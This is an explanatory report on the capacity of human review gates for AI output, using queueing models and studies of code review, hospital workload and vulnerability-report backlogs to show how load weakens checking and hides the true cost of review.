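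The ledger also contains work that never needed doing. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 217 fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that findings waited so long that others found the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, so the number is weak evidence of waiting. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of stale reports.

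Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Anthropic therefore lets projects opt in to receiving reports without human review. This reduces the security firms' work but leaves maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified reports. Cornelißen reports that since late October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

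The snapshots show where findings are piling up, but not how busy the maintainers are. The 680 projects are separate queues, and although they average 7.5 reports each, a few may be swamped while many aren't. The figures also leave out reports from other sources and maintainers' available hours. Without those, nobody can tell whether the maintainers' throughput is still rising, has levelled off or is falling.

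Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027, because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. The company says it will include a patch where possible and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports. Unlike an expired purchase order, an expired report stays on the maintainers' list, and fixing the flaw becomes more urgent because Anthropic publishes it.

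## Do reviewers check less carefully when the queue is long?

The waiting-time formulas assume that reviewers work at a fixed pace, but a reviewer who sees a long list may speed up by checking less.

### A reviewer who speeds up

Suppose the reviewer at the example gate averages 6 minutes per request (10 an hour) when four or fewer requests are open, and 3 minutes (20 an hour) when five or more are open. If arrivals are Poisson and review times are exponential, the balancing argument used to derive the Erlang C formula also gives the average waits here.

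| Arrivals per hour | Average wait at a fixed pace | Average wait if the reviewer speeds up | Reviews finished at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 4% |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 9 minutes | 19% |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 10 minutes | 29% |
| 11 | no long-run average | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 15 | no long-run average | 18 minutes | 71% |

When the reviewer speeds up, delays rise less steeply as requests increase, and the reviewer can keep up with 11 or 15 requests an hour. Above 20 an hour, the backlog grows without limit even at the faster pace.

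The overload now appears as weaker checking. Suppose one request in ten contains an error, and the reviewer catches 90% of errors at the normal pace and 60% at the faster pace. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer misses about one error at 8 requests an hour, two at 11 and nearly four at 15. A manager who watched only the average wait would see it rise from 9 minutes to 12 while the number of missed errors doubled.

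Short waits don't show that an approval gate is working well, since a reviewer who approved everything unread would produce the shortest waits. But faster reviews aren't always worse, because a busy reviewer may save time by putting off e-mail or writing shorter comments.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out the condition a team must meet to review everything properly:

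number of requests × proper review time ≤ reviewer time available

Proper review time is the time a reviewer needs to check a request as thoroughly as the institution requires. It can be much longer than the service time recorded at the gate.

At 15 requests an hour, 6-minute reviews would take 90 minutes of reviewer time every hour, and one reviewer has only 60, so the gate fails the capacity condition. But the reviewer who speeds up averages 3.9 minutes per request, which keeps the queue stable at a recorded utilization of 96%.

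Naito's coverage ratio is the review time available divided by the review time needed, which here is 60/90, or two-thirds. If the reviewer still spends 6 minutes on each request, a third of the requests must either wait in a growing backlog or go through unread. If the reviewer opens them all, each can get only 4 minutes on average. The team can avoid both outcomes only by finding more reviewer time or sending the gate fewer requests.

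Weaker checking also reduces the number of errors in the gate's records, so a manager could easily conclude that the AI system had improved. At 15 requests an hour, with errors in one request out of ten, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors finds 1.35 an hour, while one who catches 60% finds 0.9.

A gate that meets the condition today may not meet it for long. By Naito's formula, a team that starts with twice the reviewer time it needs will reach its limit in 2.6 years if the review work grows by 30% a year and reviewer time stays the same.

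Proper review time is hard to measure, and Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The paper's best evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This suggests that cutting review time weakens the review, but it doesn't show that reviewers cut the time themselves when the queue is long, because the office sets the hours.

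An organisation can also plan for quick reviews from the start. Xiao criticises staffing models for treating service rates as fixed. In Xiao's model, doctors can either confirm an AI diagnosis in 5 minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make their own in 10 minutes, with 95% accuracy. At 50 patients an hour, a platform needs at least five doctors for the quick method and nine for the slower one, but the quick method produces 5 wrong diagnoses an hour instead of 2.5.

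The doctors in Xiao's model don't respond to the length of the queue. They choose the careful method only if they bear more than 60% of the loss from an error. In the worked example, the platform's cheapest plan is to hire five doctors and make them bear 40% of the loss, so they don't choose the careful method.

### When a reviewer should skip the check

Bartolucci and Vivo ask how a reviewer should divide limited time among AI drafts. The reviewer glances at each draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error, using signs such as vague citations or missing calculations. Checking the draft for r hours lowers that probability to πe^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill at finding errors.

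Each hour of checking costs θ, because other requests have to wait, and a missed error costs K. The expected cost of a draft is therefore

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start of a review, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ an hour and costs θ an hour. It is worth starting only if κKπ is greater than θ, which means

π > θ/(κK)

The reviewer should pass any draft below this threshold unread. Above it, the reviewer should keep checking until the benefit of continuing falls to θ, which happens when the remaining probability of an error has fallen to θ/(κK). The threshold is therefore also the risk that remains in every draft the reviewer does check. Writing π* for the threshold, the best review time is

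r = (1/κ) ln(π/π*)

For example, suppose every 2 minutes of checking halves the remaining risk and the threshold on a quiet day is 0.5%. A draft with a 4% risk gets 6 minutes, enough to halve the risk three times. If the queue grows until delay is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 2% and the same draft gets 2 minutes. If delay is eight times as harmful, the threshold is 4% and the draft gets no check.

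The delay added by longer reviews rises steeply with utilization. In the M/M/1 model, making every review one second longer adds 3 seconds to the average wait at 50% utilization, 24 seconds at 80% and 99 seconds at 90%. Longer reviews also raise utilization, as do missed errors, which return as rework. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore solve for a value of θ that matches the congestion it produces.

The worked example compares two mixes of drafts that arrive at the same rate. In the riskier mix, more drafts are likely to contain errors, so the average draft takes more human time, including rework. Utilization rises from 50% to 62%, and the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. The error probability below which a draft gets no checking rises from 0.106 to 0.329, so a draft with a 0.25 probability of error would get some checking in the ordinary mix but none in the riskier one.

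In this example, which uses Bartolucci and Vivo's parameters, the share of drafts that pass unread falls from about 25% in the ordinary mix to about 10% in the riskier one, where fewer drafts look safe. It would be under 2% in the riskier mix if the threshold had stayed at 0.106. The effect is larger on the drafts that the reviewer checks, which have a 33% chance of containing an error after review instead of 11%.

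This is a rational response in a model, and Bartolucci and Vivo didn't observe any reviewers. The modelled reviewer estimates risk correctly, spends no time on the first glance and minimises the combined penalty for delays and errors. The threshold also depends on the penalties they chose. In their example, a missed error counts only as much as one request waiting four hours. A gate that guards large payments would have a lower threshold.

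Real reviewers can also reject or postpone a draft, but the model leaves out these options. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 code reviewers. Respondents said they were more likely to defer, redirect, audit or reject an AI-written change if it lacked a clear rationale, evidence of testing or a responsible owner. A busy reviewer who rejects doubtful requests lets fewer errors through than one who approves them, but may also reject good work.

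### What hospital records show

Hospitals record how busy they are and how long they spend on each patient, so researchers can test whether staff work faster when they are busy. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) analysed two services at a large American teaching hospital.

One was patient transport, in which staff move patients around the building. Across 17,000 trips averaging about 13 minutes, a 20% increase in the share of busy transporters shortened trips by about 3%. Transporters can't skip part of a trip, so they probably worked faster. The hospital kept no record of mistakes such as taking a patient to the wrong place.

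The other service was heart and chest surgery, where the hospital could save time by sending patients home sooner. In the main estimate, based on 2,740 patients, a 10% increase in bed occupancy shortened stays by about 20%, or more than two days, but in another version of the model the reduction was only about 6%. When Kc and Terwiesch compared each stay with the length they predicted from the patient's medical risks, the same increase in occupancy led to discharge 0.7 days earlier than predicted.

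Each day of early discharge was associated with 14% higher odds of death in the following 30 days. Such deaths were rare, so this meant fewer than one extra death per 1,000 patients. The speed-up also didn't last. Patients stayed about 2% longer if occupancy had been one percentage point above normal for the week before they arrived.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* examines two years of records from 203 California hospitals and finds a limit to the speed-up. As occupancy rose, stays first grew longer, then shorter as hospitals discharged patients early. Above 93% occupancy, stays grew longer again. The data suggest that the patients who remained needed more care.

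Approval gates could follow a similar curve if reviewers clear the easy requests first and are left with the hard ones. Waits would stay short at first as load increased, then rise even faster than the standard formulas predict. This is an analogy, because neither hospital study covers people whose job is to approve or reject someone else's work.

### What code reviews show

The most direct evidence about reviewers' workload predates AI agents. According to the research summary *modern code review performance and human factors*, a study of Mozilla found that reviewers with more pending requests were worse at detecting bugs. Another study of Android, LibreOffice, OpenStack and Qt found that busier reviewers were less likely to accept invitations to review. Busy reviewers may receive the most difficult changes, so the Mozilla result doesn't prove that workload caused the missed bugs.

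He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Their records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

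The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. One would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and dealt with everything else quickly.

Other things changed along with load, however. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company began to approve some changes automatically. Reviewers may have written fewer comments because an AI tool had already made the comments they would have written. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, though.

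The company's delays also show that waits can shorten without any increase in review capacity. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, the step that adds a change to the shared code. Overall delays then fell in early 2026 because more of the work bypassed careful human review. But among pull requests that still received a human comment, one in ten took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before volume rose.

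Reviewers in public projects have also approved more and commented less as they did more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

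A growing backlog could explain all three changes, but reviewers may also have learned to trust the agents or fallen into a habit of approving. The study didn't measure how many requests each reviewer had waiting, and it found almost no correlation between delay and approval. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but a follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined 10,104 comments from the same data and found no steady decline in how varied, specific or constructive they were.

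*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after AI agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects without agents as a control group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, which is a reason not to attribute the change to the agents.

Awan concludes that the change reflects wider trends in software development. Without the control group, agents would have appeared to cause the change. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of load, because projects without agents may have become busier too.

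### Code that nobody reviewed

The gate's log records an approval even if the reviewer hasn't read the request. In code repositories, the share of changes that developers merge without any human review is a clearer measure.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked how many merged pull requests in public projects had received no human review. Among those written by agents, the share fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for those written by people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of all pull requests without human review instead rose from 11% to 32%.

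These figures depend on who counts as a reviewer. In the public projects, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

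Agarwal and colleagues attribute the fall in unreviewed work in public projects to a change in developers' attitudes, from merging agents' work unchecked to reviewing it much as they would a person's. At the company, unreviewed work increased as the load on reviewers doubled, but managers had also chosen to send more work to automated review. Neither study records how many requests were waiting when a change went through unreviewed, so neither can separate the effect of a long queue from a decision that the change didn't need human review.

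## Why does the cost of each review understate the cost of the gate?

Managers usually calculate the cost of an approval gate by multiplying the minutes each review takes by the reviewer's wage, then adding what they pay for the AI's work. Reviews at the example gate take 6 minutes on average, so when the load rises from 8 requests an hour to 9, the ninth costs 6 minutes of wages, the same as each of the others. But it also raises the average wait from 24 minutes to 54, which the calculation leaves out.

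### The usual calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, published a careful version of this calculation. They work at OpenAI and had tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. In one of their scenarios, an expert gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of doing the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For w, they used the share of comparisons in which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human's.

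A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wages for these occupations. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes and cost $361. With GPT-5, w was 39%, and the method was 1.18 times cheaper than working by hand. Leaving out the cost of reviews and repairs would have made GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper. Models have since improved a great deal, which raises w but doesn't change the form of the calculation.

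In Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation, a hundred tasks cost a hundred times as much as one, whether the expert has a free week or a month's backlog. They list several things they leave out, including rare catastrophic mistakes, but waiting isn't on the list.

Suppose an expert who does these tasks by hand is busy 90% of the time. Reviewing GPT-5's work and redoing the failures would take about 355 minutes per task instead of 404, which would lower utilization to 79%. In the M/M/1 model, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion would fall by more than half, although the expert's time per task would fall by only 12%. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, each task would take about 14% more of the expert's time than doing it by hand. That would push utilization to 103%, and the backlog would grow without limit. The usual calculation,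 based on time per task, therefore understates both the benefit of a good model and the harm of a bad one.

### A fixed price for asking a person

Machine-learning researchers made a similar assumption when they began to train systems to ask for help. Their field, learning to defer, studies how a system should choose which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace the field to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, in which a classifier could decline to answer at a fixed cost.

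In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed that the system should also learn from the person's strengths and weaknesses. If a doctor is even worse than the system at spotting a certain kind of melanoma, the system should decide those cases, even when its confidence is low. Their training objective adds the system's errors on the cases it decides to the person's errors on the rest. It can also include a constant penalty, γ, for each case the system passes to the person.

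If the reviewer never makes mistakes, this means the system should ask whenever pK is greater than γ, where p is the system's chance of being wrong, K is the cost of an error, and γ is the cost of asking. Because γ is constant, the system sends the reviewer the same cases whether they are idle or have forty requests waiting. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) lets the cost of asking depend on the case, so a long contract can cost more to review than a short one, but that cost still doesn't depend on how many other cases are waiting.

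*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues that a fixed cost per review suits crowdsourcing but not a team of fraud investigators or radiologists. A company that uses crowdsourcing pays for each answer and can buy more of them. A salaried team's wages don't change when one more case arrives, but the extra case adds delay. The paper's own model keeps a fixed charge for each review and adds a cost for every hour that cases spend in the queue.

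Lykouris and Weng made a similar change for social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the cost of sending one more case to a reviewer is the cost of its review plus the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue.

### How much delay one request adds

In the M/M/1 model, this increase has a simple formula. A backlog of L requests accumulates L request-hours at the gate every hour. Since utilization is λτ,

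L = λτ/(1 − λτ)

If the arrival rate rises slightly, the extra request-hours per extra request are given by the slope of L:

dL/dλ = τ/(1 − λτ)² = τ/(1 − ρ)²

At 90% utilization and 6 minutes per review, one more request adds 600 minutes to the total time that requests spend at the gate. The new request spends 60 of those minutes there, 54 waiting and 6 in review. The other 540 are extra waiting time for other requests.

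| Utilization | Review time | Extra request's own time at the gate | Delay to other requests | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 540 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes | 120 minutes | 2,280 minutes | 2,400 minutes |

The usual calculation includes only the review time, which is the same in every row. For each minute an extra request spends at the gate, it delays other requests by a total of ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, a number equal to the average backlog.

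*Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (Jacobovic and Mandjes, 2022) traces how this delay spreads, building on a 1998 result by Haviv and Ritov. Suppose the extra request needs exactly 6 minutes and arrives at a gate that runs at 90% utilization and takes requests in order of arrival. On average, it finds 54 minutes of work ahead of it. Because requests keep arriving, the reviewer would need an average of nine hours to clear the line even without the extra request, and an average of 81 others join in that time. Each of them waits 6 minutes longer, for a total of 486 minutes. Without the extra request, the reviewer would now be idle. Instead, 6 minutes of work remain, which delays a few later requests by another 27 minutes in total, on average.

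The total is 513 minutes. The table gives 540 because review times vary in the M/M/1 model, and long reviews cause disproportionately more delay. At the same gate, a one-hour review adds 126 hours to other requests' waits. That is nearly 15 times the delay caused by a 6-minute review, although it takes only ten times as long.

An extra request delays the requests that arrive after it, so the person or agent who submits it doesn't see the delay. A reviewer who looks at the queue when the request comes in can't see it either.

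Pooling reviewers reduces the delay that an extra request causes. At 80% utilization, an extra request adds about 23 minutes to other requests' waits when five reviewers share one queue, compared with 120 minutes when each reviewer has a separate list.

Waiting time can't be priced at a wage rate, because its cost depends on how soon people need the requests. The 540 minutes may cost nothing if nobody needs the other requests until tomorrow, but a great deal if each one holds up a customer.

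### Why a surcharge on each review doesn't fix the problem

Accountants have faced the same problem in factories. Gietzmann and Monahan (1993), in *Absorption versus Direct Costing*, modelled a factory that accepts or rejects orders as they arrive at random. Under direct costing, the factory accepts any order that earns more than the cost of holding that order until it is finished. Direct costing ignores the order's effect on later, possibly more profitable orders, so it can only understate the cost, and the factory accepts too many orders. Absorption costing charges each order a share of the factory's fixed costs as a rough substitute for that effect. This can overstate or understate the cost, but profits are higher than under direct costing as long as the share isn't too high.

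The delay a review causes to other requests rises from 12 minutes at 50% utilization to 540 minutes at 90%. If a manager added a fixed surcharge to the cost of each review to account for this delay, it would be too high in quiet periods or too low in busy ones.

Dividing the reviewer's paid time by the number of requests handled is worse, because the result falls as the delay from each request grows. It is 12 paid minutes per request at 50% utilization and less than 7 at 90%, which makes the gate appear more efficient at the higher utilization.

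Another approach limits how many cases each reviewer receives, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) does for learning to defer. These limits can prevent overload, but they don't measure the delay that cases within the limit cause. Gietzmann and Monahan criticise the idea that capacity costs nothing until it runs out, as if a firm needed "a bell that rings when capacity is reached". In their factory, an order can impose a cost on later orders even when average utilization is well below 100%.

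### How AI help can lengthen the wait

The average human time per task can also mislead a manager deciding whether to use AI. Bartolucci and Vivo describe what they call the variance wedge, in which AI help reduces that average but lengthens waits because a few tasks need a lot of rework. In their AI-draft example above, the average falls from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, while cs² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

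AI saves 15% of the labour at any volume, according to the usual calculation. But waiting times, calculated with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, depend on how many tasks arrive.

| Tasks per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Total time by hand | Total time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 hours | 0.33 hours | 1.24 hours | 1.18 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.83 hours | 1.00 hours | 1.83 hours | 1.85 hours |
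| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours |
| 1.0 | no long-run average | 5.42 hours | no long-run average | 6.27 hours |

The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, working by hand gives shorter waits, and above it AI does. In general, AI shortens the wait if

[1 + cs²(AI)]/[1 + cs²(hand)] < [τ(hand)/τ(AI)]² · [1 − ρ(AI)]/[1 − ρ(hand)]

The left side is the increase in unevenness, about 2.05 in the example. Bartolucci and Vivo call the right side the variance budget, the largest increase the time savings can offset. The budget is 1.70 at 0.6 tasks an hour and 3.25 at 0.9. It grows with the load because a small saving matters more to a busy team. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI raises the team's free time from 10% to 23.5%.

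In this example, AI lengthens the total time from a task's arrival to its completion by little more than a minute at most, and only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive per hour. At 0.6 tasks per hour, a task waits about 10 minutes longer with AI, but the work itself takes 9 minutes less. The increase would be larger if AI saved less time or if rework were rarer but longer.

In the model, the wait either rises or falls steadily as the AI's share of tasks grows, so the wait is shortest when the AI handles every task or none. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that this result depends on treating all tasks as alike. A team that can tell which tasks suit the AI may do best by using it for only some of them.

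### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

A team that can't keep up by hand has a more basic problem than uneven work. If a share x of tasks goes through the AI, the average task needs τ(hand) − x[τ(hand) − τ(AI)] hours of human attention. Multiplied by the arrival rate, this must be less than C, the hours of attention available per hour. Solving for x gives Bartolucci and Vivo's condition:

x > [λτ(hand) − C]/(λ[τ(hand) − τ(AI)])

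This works only if AI takes less human time per task than working by hand, rework included.

Suppose 1.1 tasks an hour reach the team in the example, which has one hour of attention available per hour. If the team did every task by hand, it would fall further behind every day. It can keep up if more than 61% of tasks go through the AI. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, it can't keep up even if every task goes through the AI.

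Waits can be long even when people keep up with the work. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the average wait is about 35 hours if three-quarters of tasks go through the AI and 14 hours if all of them do.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a company can make the AI look better than it is by counting only some of the rework. If customers or another department deal with the errors, the reviewers' records show a lower τ(AI). The condition may then appear to hold even though the company has only moved the work elsewhere.

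### If the rework comes back later

The model treats a review and any rework that follows as one continuous job. In the example, every task gets half an hour of review, and 15% then need rework, which takes 2.3 hours on average and which the team finishes before starting the next task. At many gates, the reviewer would instead approve the output and move on, and the error would be found weeks later.

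Suppose errors surface long after review and at scattered times, so repairs reach the team as separate jobs, roughly as Poisson arrivals. At 0.6 tasks an hour, the average wait is then 0.78 hours per visit to the team. Tasks that need repair wait twice, which raises the average to 0.90 hours per task. This is still longer than the 0.83 hours by hand, but shorter than the 1.00 hours when the team reviews and repairs in one sitting, because other tasks can go between the two visits. AI now gives shorter waits than working by hand above about 0.69 tasks an hour, instead of 0.76.

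If the team always does new reviews before repairs, the average wait falls to 0.71 hours per task, less than when the tasks are done by hand. The variance wedge disappears at this arrival rate, but each repair waits 1.1 hours. That may be too long if the error is a payment that has already gone out.

These calculations assume that a delayed repair takes no longer than an immediate one. But a reviewer may need time to understand the case again, and other work may by then depend on the error. Errors may also reach the team in a burst, for example after a quarterly audit.

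Delayed rework can make an overloaded team appear rescued when it isn't. The delay doesn't change the condition for rescuing the team, because the total work is the same. Suppose 1.3 tasks an hour go through the AI and repairs come back after three months. For those three months, reviews fill only 65% of the team's time, and a manager judging the AI would see a team with about a third of its time free. Then repairs add another 45%, total utilization reaches about 110%, and the backlog starts to grow.

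### When the simple calculation is enough

Multiplying review time by wages estimates the gate's cost well when an extra request delays few others. At 20% utilization, a 6-minute review adds about 2 minutes to other requests' waits. Saketos and colleagues tested rules for passing medical questions from a language model to simulated experts, comparing one that considered the queue with one that ignored it. Considering the queue brought no benefit when the experts always finished a review before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower.

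Average utilization can be low even when requests pile up at certain times. In the overnight backlog example, utilization is 45% if the reviewer takes 3 minutes per request. But an extra request that arrives overnight delays an average of about 32 others by 3 minutes each, or more than an hour and a half in total.

The simple calculation also works if the company hires reviewers by the task and can always find more. The price of a review then covers the time reviewers spend waiting for work, and an extra request doesn't lengthen the line. The company is less likely to always find more reviewers when it needs specialists. If only a few lawyers can approve a certain kind of contract, requests will wait for them even if the company pays by the contract.

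Work that isn't urgent, such as an expense claim nobody needs until the end of the month, can sit in a queue for days without harm, provided the reviewers have enough time to clear the queue eventually. But it can still hold up urgent requests behind it if the reviewers take everything in order of arrival.

Jacobovic and Mandjes discuss a similar case, in which an emergency room lets an ordinary patient use an empty bed reserved for urgent patients. By their formula, if a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time starts a 6-minute expense claim only when nothing else is waiting, the claim adds an average total of 27 minutes to other requests' waits instead of 513. The claim itself would wait an average of nine hours.

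## What do records from software teams show?

Code review is the best-recorded approval gate for AI output. Platforms such as GitHub log when someone opens a pull request, when reviewers comment on or approve it, and when it is merged into the shared code. Many companies also track when the finished work reaches users. Economists have used these records to measure what happens when coding agents start submitting more work for review.

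### Coding agents at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted coding agents at different times, so they could compare each adopter with firms that adopted later or never did. For example, if pull requests rose by 40% at firms that had just adopted agents and by 17% at firms still without them, Chen and Stratton would attribute the 23-percentage-point difference to the agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

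The design assumes that without agents both groups would have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because a firm's adoption date depends partly on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take. The assumption fails if firms tend to change something else when they adopt agents, such as their rules for approving code.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews also took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports the size of these effects. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, from a French developer site, reports the same figure for review time.

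Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, with 445 million events from 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
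| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Share of pull requests sent back | from 13% to about 25% | no figure in Woodruff's summary |
| Completed tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

A task counts as completed when a firm closes its issue in Jira, a task tracker, once the code is in use. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. Their November estimate is above 12%, perhaps because agents improved or the set of firms changed. The often-repeated finding that agents add no finished work comes from the August version. Pull requests still grew about 2.6 times as much as completed tasks.

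A count of tasks would not show a shift towards larger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Firms might also have maintained the same output with fewer engineers. The August estimates show no significant fall in engineering jobs, but they are too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

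### From code written to software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. The earliest tools complete code as a developer types. Later ones write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest tools work alone on a task and submit a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They checked the method by applying it to coding tools that don't use AI. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations.

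| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the drop in growth between lines of code and releases happens before anybody reviews the code. Lines of code grow by a factor of 17.3 and pull requests by a factor of 2.5, which is about twice the factor for releases. A queue for review can't explain the drop from 17.3 to 2.5. AI tools may write longer code for the same change, or developers may discard much of the generated code.

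Review could explain part of the drop from pull requests to releases, but a release can contain one change or a hundred. A project that releases monthly might double the number of changes in each release without releasing more often. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post about the paper of the same name, objects that software development isn't a conveyor belt, since a single commit often changes fifty files.

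Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means that AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs start with equal weight, output in this kind of model is

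Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the AI-assisted work reaching the stage and H the human effort there, each set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%.

An approval gate at full capacity has a similar ceiling, but this formula doesn't include waiting time and would fit equally well if the scarce human effort went into planning, testing or publicity. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A review backlog can't explain the lack of use, because people could already download these apps.

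The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Many public projects have one developer and no separate reviewer, so Chen and Stratton's company records are a better test of the queueing models.

### What developers report

People who work on software often describe review as the constraint. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Madrona, a technology investor, asked in its survey *On to the Next Bottleneck* where bottlenecks had moved. The queue for code review was named by 57% of respondents, and unclear requirements by 49%.

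Faros AI, another vendor, compared records from more than 10,000 developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. Their pull requests were also 154% larger, so reviewers had about two and a half times as much code to read in each one. Pull request size did not change significantly in Chen and Stratton's August data, so the longer review times there are harder to explain by reading alone.

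### Does queueing explain the longer reviews?

The August figures are enough to estimate how much the review load grew. Suppose each return costs a full extra review, and a second review is as likely as the first to end in another return. By the formula for returned work, a pull request then needs 1/(1 − p) reviews on average, where p is the share sent back. With 23% more pull requests and p rising from 0.13 to 0.25, the load grows by a factor of

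1.23 × (1 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.43

In the M/M/1 model, time at the gate is τ/(1 − ρ). A 43% rise in load multiplies this time by (1 − ρ)/(1 − 1.43ρ), where ρ is the utilization before the firm adopted agents. This factor is 1.49, matching the reported rise in review time, if utilization was about 44% before adoption and rose to about 62%. If the reported time covers all of a pull request's visits to the reviewer, utilization before adoption would be about 34%.

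This match is weak evidence for queueing because nobody measured the starting utilization. A different assumed value would have matched a much larger or smaller increase.

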